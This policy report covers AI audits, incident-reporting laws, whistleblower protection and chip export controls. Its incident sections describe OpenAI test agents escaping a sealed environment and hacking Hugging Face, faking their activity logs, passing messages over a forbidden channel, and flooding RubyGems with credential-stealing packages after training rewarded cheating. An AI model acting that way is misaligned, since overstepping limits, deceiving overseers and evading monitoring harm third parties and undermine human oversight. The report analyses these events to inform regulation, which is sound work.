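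The company and its reviewer reached the same conclusion but disagreed about most of the reasons for it. That disagreement will matter more as models improve, because reassurance based on a model's limits no longer holds once models overcome those limits.

The October review came before METR's embedded access. Jurkovic and colleagues, who call the review relatively lightweight, worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could test Anthropic's reasoning but not check its facts. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

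METR had far more information in November, when it used extensive internal data to examine a separate part of the risk report, on AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the published report would have found it very hard to reach that conclusion.

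This access came with secrecy about the evidence. In a companion assessment, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the material METR found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. METR's terms reduce the problem by letting it disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing parts. Letting a regulator read the unredacted version would reduce it further. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials read verifiers' unredacted reports and challenge redactions in the public versions that seemed too broad.

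### Security, cost and the shortage of auditors

Companies can fairly object that every person with inside access gives spies or thieves another way in, and that an auditor who knows the weak points in a company's defences is a valuable target. The usual solution is for auditors to work on the company's premises or computers. METR's staff work on Anthropic's hardware, and the FRONTIER Act lets developers insist on review at their own premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Almost nothing in an audit requires taking away a copy of the weights. Companies can also use security rules as an excuse to obstruct audits, so the bill requires restrictions on verifiers to be narrow and verifiers' reports to describe any serious limit on what they could see. It gives the yearly auditors no equally clear protection.

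Cost is a weaker objection for the companies these laws cover. If an audit cost $5 million a year, a developer that only just qualified as large under the FRONTIER Act would spend $15 million on audits over three years, or 1.5% of the $1 billion it spent on AI in that time. For a developer in the top tier, the share would be at most 0.15%. OpenAI has endorsed the bill's audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, which suggests that it expects to bear the expense. The engineers' time is probably a bigger burden than the fee, especially for a company racing a rival.

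The shortage of auditors is the hardest of the three problems. Most of the people best able to judge frontier models work for the companies that build them, and the few outside groups are already busy. METR has staff inside Anthropic and is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. Goodfire, another of the four, took investment from Anthropic in 2025. Such ties don't prove bias, but a strict independence rule could exclude much of the existing field.

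Supporters reply that a legal duty creates demand, and that firms will train people once the work is profitable. Illinois has left time for this by delaying its audits until 2028, and DLA Piper reports that Virginia has ordered a study of whether licensed verifiers are feasible. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie guide to SB 53, says that California also needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. But demand may arrive before expertise does. Large accounting firms could quickly supply people who know how to check that a committee met and a form was signed, which would satisfy much of a compliance audit but miss the technical questions.

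The FRONTIER Act lets verifiers hire specialist subcontractors and protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. That protection should attract more applicants, but it also removes a reason to be careful, so the main remaining incentive is the threat of losing the licence. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent. The duty to hire a verifier begins only a year after the department first licenses one with room for a client. If no organisation can meet the standard, the largest developers will never have to undergo an adequacy assessment.

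## Incident reports, investigations and whistleblowers

Audits and evaluations are scheduled, but a model can fail at any time, so incident reporting laws require developers to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. How much the authorities learn depends mostly on which events developers must report.

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, such as an AI agent deleting a hospital's patient records. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, through luck or because someone stepped in, such as an engineer stopping the agent just before it deletes the records. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. If the agent has permission to delete records but doesn't need it, that permission is a hazard, even if the agent never uses it.

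Aviation shows why near misses are worth reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning other airlines.

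### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting law must specify who reports, which events count, how soon the report is due, what it contains, who receives it and what the recipient can do next. A weakness in any of these can make the others ineffective. For example, a one-hour deadline achieves little if hardly any events trigger it.

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

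- someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

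The threshold for a catastrophic risk is again more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, copies the list but drops the words about death and injury, so any theft of weights or loss of control counts.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Contents | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The four events above | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, any link to internal use | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
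| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Closely follows SB 53 | 72 hours | Much the same as SB 53 | New office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | Chain of events, model involved, harm, response, and causes as they become known | AI Office |
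| FRONTIER Act (July text) | SB 53's events, without the injury requirement for weight theft and loss of control | 72 hours from a reasonable belief, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, why the event qualifies, any link to internal use, and whatever else regulations require | Commerce Department, or law enforcement in the 24-hour cases |

The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter as much as its length. Under SB 53, the period begins on the day a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company could spend weeks deciding whether an event qualifies before the period starts. Under the federal bill, it begins when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for delay.

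Early reports are often incomplete or wrong, so the EU's code has developers report in stages. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In California, a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but doesn't have to.

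The public will see little of this information. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department send similar totals to Congress and the president from 2028, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive the individual reports.

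### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, although no human had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards and given them hard hacking exercises in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were looking for the answers to the exercises and had worked out that Hugging Face might have them.

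The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reported no evidence that they had tampered with the public models on its site. About 1,200 agents were involved, and some 700 of them joined the attack, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI.

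The victim, Hugging Face, noticed the intrusion before the developer, OpenAI, did. Hugging Face stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says an alert on its own network on 19 July led it to connect its agents to the attack the next day, and it announced this on 21 July. California's lawsuit instead alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. Its August report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that in late May one of the company's teams saw agents exchanging messages through a channel they weren't supposed to have and reaching the internet when they shouldn't. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the May behavior was. They fixed the immediate faults, and the hacking tests resumed.

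Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on public sale on 9 July when the agents were already active, played a smaller part. This matters a good deal in European law.

### Which laws would have required a report?

California had the only American frontier AI law in force that July, and the state told reporters that the attack fell below the law's threshold. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, the agents didn't steal a model's weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

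The deception category is the closest fit. According to LawAI, some agents faked the records of their own activity, and the exercise was designed to test hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But a report would still have depended on whether the behaviour showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI argues that no developer can make that judgment with confidence, and that a company that would rather not report can always find a reason to answer no. The research model also may not have been a frontier model. OpenAI calls it comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but LawAI found no public figure showing whether its training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

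OpenAI did report the attack to the EU's AI Office, but this is weak evidence that European law works better, because LawAI shows that the legal duty to report was doubtful. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, the finished products built around models. Legislators wrote the definition before they added the rules on general-purpose models, and never adapted it. Of the harms it lists, only serious harm to property could plausibly fit a break-in like this one, and "property" there appears to mean physical objects. California's SB 53 is better on this point because it defines property to include intangible things.

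The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, has similar wording. One example in the guidelines is a model exfiltrating its own weights, which implies that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. LawAI rightly finds this reading persuasive, since the duty exists to tell regulators about emerging risks, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

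The AI Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, so the research model alone might not have triggered the duty to report. GPT-5.6 Sol probably did, because the definition covers incidents to which a model contributes even indirectly, and a useful report would then have had to describe the research model too. If OpenAI had been testing only the research model, it could reasonably have argued that it didn't have to report the incident to the EU, even though the attack on Hugging Face would have been much the same.

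The FRONTIER Act would have covered the break-in more clearly if at least one of the models exceeded the bill's compute threshold. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but agents that leave a sealed environment and attack another company surely qualify. If the reporting period began on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report. The period could arguably have begun in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. A report then would have given the government about six weeks' warning. It is uncertain whether a court would treat one team's observation as the company's knowledge.

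Another federal bill would not have required a report of the attack. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, would require reports of loss of control and a few other events only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger, but they had drafted the bill before the attack was disclosed. Exempting tests is sensible while the effects stay inside the test, since a hacking evaluation is meant to find out whether a model can hack, but the exemption should not apply once the model has broken into somebody else's servers.

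### The incident that OpenAI didn't report

In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI reports that OpenAI didn't notify the AI Office, and suspects that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty was at least part of the reason. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

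SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report about RubyGems either, because there is no sign that anyone was injured. Under the European code, OpenAI could have argued that a flood of malicious packages was not a "serious" breach or that no model on the EU market was involved. The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the incident as a loss of control.

No one can know whether a report in May would have prevented the July attack. But regulators would at least have known that a developer's agents were interfering with outside services, and could have asked what the developer had changed before it resumed testing. Other laboratories could have checked their own test environments. A report of United's near miss at Dulles would have helped TWA in the same way.

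### California's proposed repairs

Governor Newsom responded on 18 September 2026 with an order to state agencies, *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026). Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described it as a reaction to alarm over rogue AI incidents. The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI laws, including a new definition of critical safety incidents. The definition would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large developers had recently reported.

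The order didn't change the definition, which only the legislature can do. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the agency's recommendations, which include wider incident reporting. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

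The Institute for Law & AI has published much more specific amendments. It mainly proposes basing reporting on events that anyone can observe rather than on judgments about risk. Developers would have to report unauthorized access to unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was harmed. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training or below the compute threshold. Developers would also report near misses and anything else they considered important to public safety, public health or national security.

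### Too many reports, or companies that don't look

Under a wider reporting duty, officials may receive so many trivial reports that they overlook the serious ones, and companies may avoid looking for problems they would have to report.

The proposal on models that get around controls carries the greatest risk of trivial reports. An agent that reads a file it was told not to read has technically got around a control, and a large laboratory could see this many times a day. The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem. It sets no minimum severity for a loss of control and would fine developers up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so a cautious lawyer would advise reporting almost everything.

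The number of serious cases looks manageable. California's complaint says OpenAI has admitted to roughly 80 losses of control. Even if five companies each reported that many cases in a year, officials would receive about 400 reports, while American aviation's confidential reporting system handles around 100,000 a year. A sensible compromise would be to require urgent reports when a model affects anyone outside the company, and a periodic log of events that stayed inside. Agencies could also adjust the categories as they learned which reports were useful. LawAI would let California's Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation, but the office should also be able to remove them.

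Companies that avoid looking for incidents are harder to deal with, because every deadline in these laws depends on what the developer knows. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for days before OpenAI noticed. A developer with worse monitoring would have noticed later or never, and would have had no duty to report in the meantime. Shorter deadlines make this problem worse by increasing the burden that comes with discovering an incident.

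LawAI proposes a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This is its most valuable proposal, because without it the wider definitions would mostly burden companies that already monitor their models well. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act partly address this by requiring large developers' safety frameworks to cover how they identify incidents, but a company can still promise very little monitoring.

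Wider definitions alone don't address this. Neither does the proposed catch-all for anything a developer considers important, since a company can avoid forming an opinion. Reports from outsiders help more. SB 53 already lets members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed its own account. But the Office of Emergency Services only has to review reports from developers, and can ignore the rest. It should also have to review reports from firms that have just found an intruder in their servers.

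Regulators can also encourage reports by making them safer to file. Under the EU's code, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could also treat developers as acting in good faith if they report everything, and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them.

The Carnegie guide to SB 53 points out that California also has to decide how to sort the reports it receives. Sorting is useful only if warnings then reach the people who can act on them. California can currently pass reports to the governor, the legislature, federal officials and appropriate state agencies, but the law does not authorize it to alert other developers with the same weakness. LawAI proposes allowing confidential alerts to those developers, a step that was missing in 1974.

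### Finding out why it happened

Officials learn from an incident report that something went wrong, but they need an investigation to find out why. Investigations usually take months and require access to records and people. SB 53 requires only "a short and plain statement" of the event and doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services order a technical inquiry or a follow-up.

The Hugging Face case shows how much an investigation can add. In its August account, OpenAI traced the attack partly to training that had rewarded agents for cheating, and partly to exercises that may have been impossible. None of its models had solved any of 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they tried. Other laboratories can learn from this because they also train agents by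 rewarding success and set them very hard problems.

OpenAI chose to investigate, with help from the security company CrowdStrike, and to publish what it found. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, published their own report on the models' behaviour. No American law required this much openness. But a company investigating itself has reason to stop before the findings become too damaging, and the next company may publish nothing.

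Transport has separated investigation from regulation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines or fine them. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, enter an accident site and examine the wreckage. Manufacturers and airlines can send experts to join an investigation, but not lawyers. Parties to a lawsuit for damages can't use the board's reports as evidence, which makes it easier for companies to be frank. The board can only recommend changes, so its influence depends on its reputation and on regulators' willingness to act.

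Aviation's confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976, collects reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA removes their names before it shares what it has learned. The Federal Aviation Administration generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually also avoid a penalty for it, but this protection doesn't cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents.

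This reporting model would suit individual engineers at AI companies better than the companies. A tired pilot's error is different from a company's decision to test dangerous agents without enough monitoring, and forgiving the company could reward carelessness. Anonymity is also harder to preserve in an industry with only a few large developers. A report about thousands of agents running on an experimental model would narrow the source to perhaps five companies.

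The closest American precedent in computing was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 with members from government and industry. In 2024 it published a report on how Chinese hackers broke into email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems. The board judged the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, which Microsoft would probably not have said so bluntly if it had investigated itself. The board also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate public explanation of the breach uncorrected for months.

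But the board could not subpoena anyone, so it relied on companies' cooperation. Some of its members worked for technology companies that might compete with the firm under review. It also had no protection from political change. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the members, which stopped the board's investigation of a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies.

LawAI wants California's Office of Emergency Services to be able to compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, examine the systems involved with outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve the evidence for five years. These powers resemble the NTSB's, but the proposal lacks the NTSB's separation of investigation from punishment. The office can already pass incident reports to other state agencies, so engineers might reasonably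 worry that what they told its investigators would be used in a lawsuit. A rule like the one that bars the use of NTSB reports in suits for damages would help.

If the developer keeps the model and its records, AI investigators would have an advantage over air crash investigators, because they could run the same model repeatedly in a rebuilt and properly sealed environment to see how often it misbehaves. OpenAI says that it deactivated and encrypted its research model after the attack, which would allow such tests. Deleting the model would have destroyed the best evidence, even though it would have looked equally responsible.

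### Why employees need protection

When a company doesn't report a problem, its employees may be the only people who can, but exit agreements can silence them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal its existence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and said he expected to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After the news broke, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

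The following month, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Even an engineer who correctly warned that a model was dangerous might therefore have had no protection.

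| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Employees and contractors, including former ones |
| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI |
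| Channels | State attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues; large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel | Internal channels, authorities such as the AI Office, and in some cases the public | Federal officials, Congress or people inside the company |
| Remedies | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees | Compensation and other relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

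The Governor of California (2025) announced that SB 53 protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks, but the law covers only employees who work on those risks. A salesperson who finds that the company has lied to a customer about a safety test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The law also bars companies from using contracts to prevent protected disclosures, which directly addresses agreements like OpenAI's.

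The AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous tips in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. An employee in San Francisco can use the channel, but the protection may not help her much, because it works through the national laws of EU countries, and a French or German court can do little about a dismissal in California.

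Suppose an engineer on the OpenAI team that saw the agents' activity in late May had wanted to warn the government. If she maintained servers and had no responsibility for safety, SB 53 would not have protected her. If she worked on safety, she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the activity posed a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that OpenAI had broken SB 53. Agents passing notes and reaching the internet might not have seemed to threaten 50 deaths. The high threshold that excuses companies from reporting an event can also leave employees unprotected if they report it themselves.

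The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would have protected her better. It would protect employees in any job who warn that a company has failed to address a "substantial and specific danger", even if no law forbids the company's conduct. What counts as such a danger is still open to argument, but an employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real. The bill would also stop companies from making employees sign these rights away.

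The number of people who have used SB 53's protections is not yet public. California's attorney general must publish anonymized figures on employees' reports every year, beginning in 2027.

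## Controls on computing power

Officials can look for the hardware used to train frontier models without relying on somebody to speak up, as they must with whistleblowers and incident reports. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of specialised chips, which someone has to make, ship, house and power. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their finest features.

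Governments can use this dependence in four main ways. They can restrict where chips go, keep a register of who owns them, make cloud companies check who rents them, or require monitoring features in the chips themselves.

### The size of a large training run

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act. The developer has 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice.

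30,000 × (4 × 10^14) = 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^19) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

At $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost $750 million. With cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a large town. A developer that used only 1,000 chips to avoid notice would need almost eight years.

### What compute controls assume

Compute controls are useful only if dangerous models need a lot of computing power, officials can find the places that supply it, and sellers can keep chips away from the wrong buyers. Efficiency gains weaken the first condition. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the developer in the example could match its model three years later with about 1,300 chips in the same 96 days. Controls can therefore delay the spread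 of a particular ability but probably can't prevent it. They are better at limiting who can build the most advanced model at any given time, since the leaders also benefit from greater efficiency.

Some models already need too little computing power for any practical control to stop them. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips in roughly two months, and an order for that many chips looks like ordinary business. The biology model Evo 2 took even less computing power. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to train anything, and can run even a large one on a server or two.

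Developers can also split a training run across many sites, which makes it harder to detect from satellite images or electricity records. Chips in one data centre normally exchange results after every step of training, and long-distance connections are too slow for that. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains on its own for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using sites on three continents. By the usual formula, that run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1/1,700 of the threshold. A developer that splits up a run still has to obtain the same number of chips.

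Even perfect controls would not affect a careless developer that is entitled to its chips. For example, OpenAI did not need smuggled hardware to run the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

### Export controls

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips as a class in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Exporters must apply to the Commerce Department for a licence to send chips that exceed set performance limits to restricted countries. Officials can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which gives the US government some control over production in Taiwan. Separate rules restrict the machines and fast memory that China would need to make competitive chips itself.

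The limits have changed repeatedly. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them, and China bought almost $18 billion worth before the department began requiring licences for it in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the H20. By May 2026, the US prohibited sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to Chinese customers and was licensing the older H200, reportedly with a cap of 75,000 chips per customer, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026).

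Congress may soon put parts of this policy into law. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Their agreement replaces the chambers' separate texts. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the combined bill on 8 December and that the House could vote on it the same week.

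The bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and require businesses to track their chips. It includes the MATCH Act, which would push American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a White House official under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act but that it would still stop China from buying several critical tools it can buy now. He said the bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

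The Blackwell ban would mostly stop the Trump administration from loosening an existing restriction, and it would expire before the next president takes office. H200 sales could matter more in the meantime. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the US exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

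### How well export controls have worked

China has far less computing power than the United States. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip does about a seventh of the work of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's.

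Nvidia was ahead of Huawei before the controls began, so the controls didn't create the whole gap, but they probably explain much of why it persists. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the machines that print the densest chips, and Somala and Bye doubt that China will have its own version of them before 2030.

A comparison of individual data centres supports the same conclusion. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the rooftop cooling units, estimated how much heat they could remove, and worked out from this how much power the computers could use. They inferred the likely chips from Huawei's sales figures. They estimated that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the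 capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Under the assumptions in the earlier example, the Huawei site could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 36 days, while Colossus 2 would take less than three. China can therefore train models above the American thresholds. It has much less capacity to run many experiments at once, or to serve many users while it trains the next model.

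China's main constraint doesn't seem to be buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the US, a much smaller gap than the one in AI chips. It also places Chinese models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 at the frontier. That is generous, since British and American testers found Kimi K3 weaker at hacking than the leading American models. Still, China has come close to the frontier with a small share of the world's chips.

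The Chinese developer Z.ai has reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). By July, it had switched on only part of the site. If Z.ai can fill the rest, the Huawei site will soon be a poor guide to the largest Chinese data centres.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips into China, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

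Epoch combined two estimates of chip smuggling. The first started from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's central guess is 25%, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

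Earlier estimates are broadly similar but only partly independent, because Epoch took its grey-market method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Two cases account for most of the chips in Epoch's list of allegations. In one, American prosecutors say that employees of the server maker Super Micro helped divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which sent many of them on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch treated the cases as separate in April, but an indictment in December links them. According to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), prosecutors allege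 that a Chinese electronics executive who worked on Megaspeed's behalf conspired to divert the servers. If the same chips appear in both cases, Epoch's total is too high.

The new indictment also shows how hard enforcement is. According to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the smugglers allegedly sent the real servers to China and showed American inspectors replicas. The defendants have not been convicted, and the case against them may change, but replicas can easily fool an inspector who only counts servers.

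Investigators can also use trade records to look for smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the mismatch is worth investigating but does not prove smuggling.

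### Registers of chips

An export licence covers one sale, and officials can lose track of the chip afterwards. With a register, they could track it until it was scrapped. The manufacturer would give each chip a unique identifier and record the first buyer. Owners would report when they resold a chip, moved it to another country or scrapped it, and inspectors would check that chips were at their registered locations.

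Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. Suppose a company has secretly sold 10% of its chips. If inspectors ask to see 30 chips chosen at random from the register, the chance that all 30 are present is 0.9^30, or about 4%. The inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves, because the company would show them only chips it still had. They would also need to verify each chip's identity electronically, since smugglers can copy a label.

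The evidence against Megaspeed came partly from this kind of comparison. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation that found the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. With a register, officials could routinely run the same comparison for every large owner.

The United States has no general register of AI chips. The defence bill's tracking requirement would be a step towards one, though its effect will depend on whether companies must keep checking on chips after they sell them. A register would also have to account for the chips already in circulation, which had the combined power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Owners have little reason to report old chips honestly, and a thriving second-hand market would quickly put the records out of date. Limiting the register to data centre chips, and to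 owners of perhaps a thousand or more, would leave out gamers and most universities. Smugglers could then buy through many small companies, so sellers would still have to check who was behind each order.

### Checks by cloud companies

A developer can also rent chips without having to take them across a border. At $2 an hour per chip, the 96-day training run in the example would cost about $140 million. American export rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips that are outside China, including Blackwell chips they can't buy, as long as the companies are not on a sanctions list and don't use the chips for a banned purpose.

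Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent from them. King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted those in China, those owned by companies that don't rent out chips, and those that American AI laboratories use. That left about 9 million, the most that Chinese companies could be renting. Press reports of deals suggest at least 670,000. King thinks the true figure is closer to the low end, but even 670,000 would match Epoch's central estimate for everything smugglers had brought into China.

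To control this market, a government would need cloud companies to do several things:

1. Verify each large customer's identity, including who ultimately owns it.
2. Add up the computing power that the customer and its affiliates use.
3. Report customers above a set amount, or whose use looks like a large training run.
4. Suspend service if the customer lacks a required licence or lied about its identity.

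Checks on people who rent raw computing power are similar to the steps banks follow to prevent money laundering. They are separate from checks on people who use a finished AI model.

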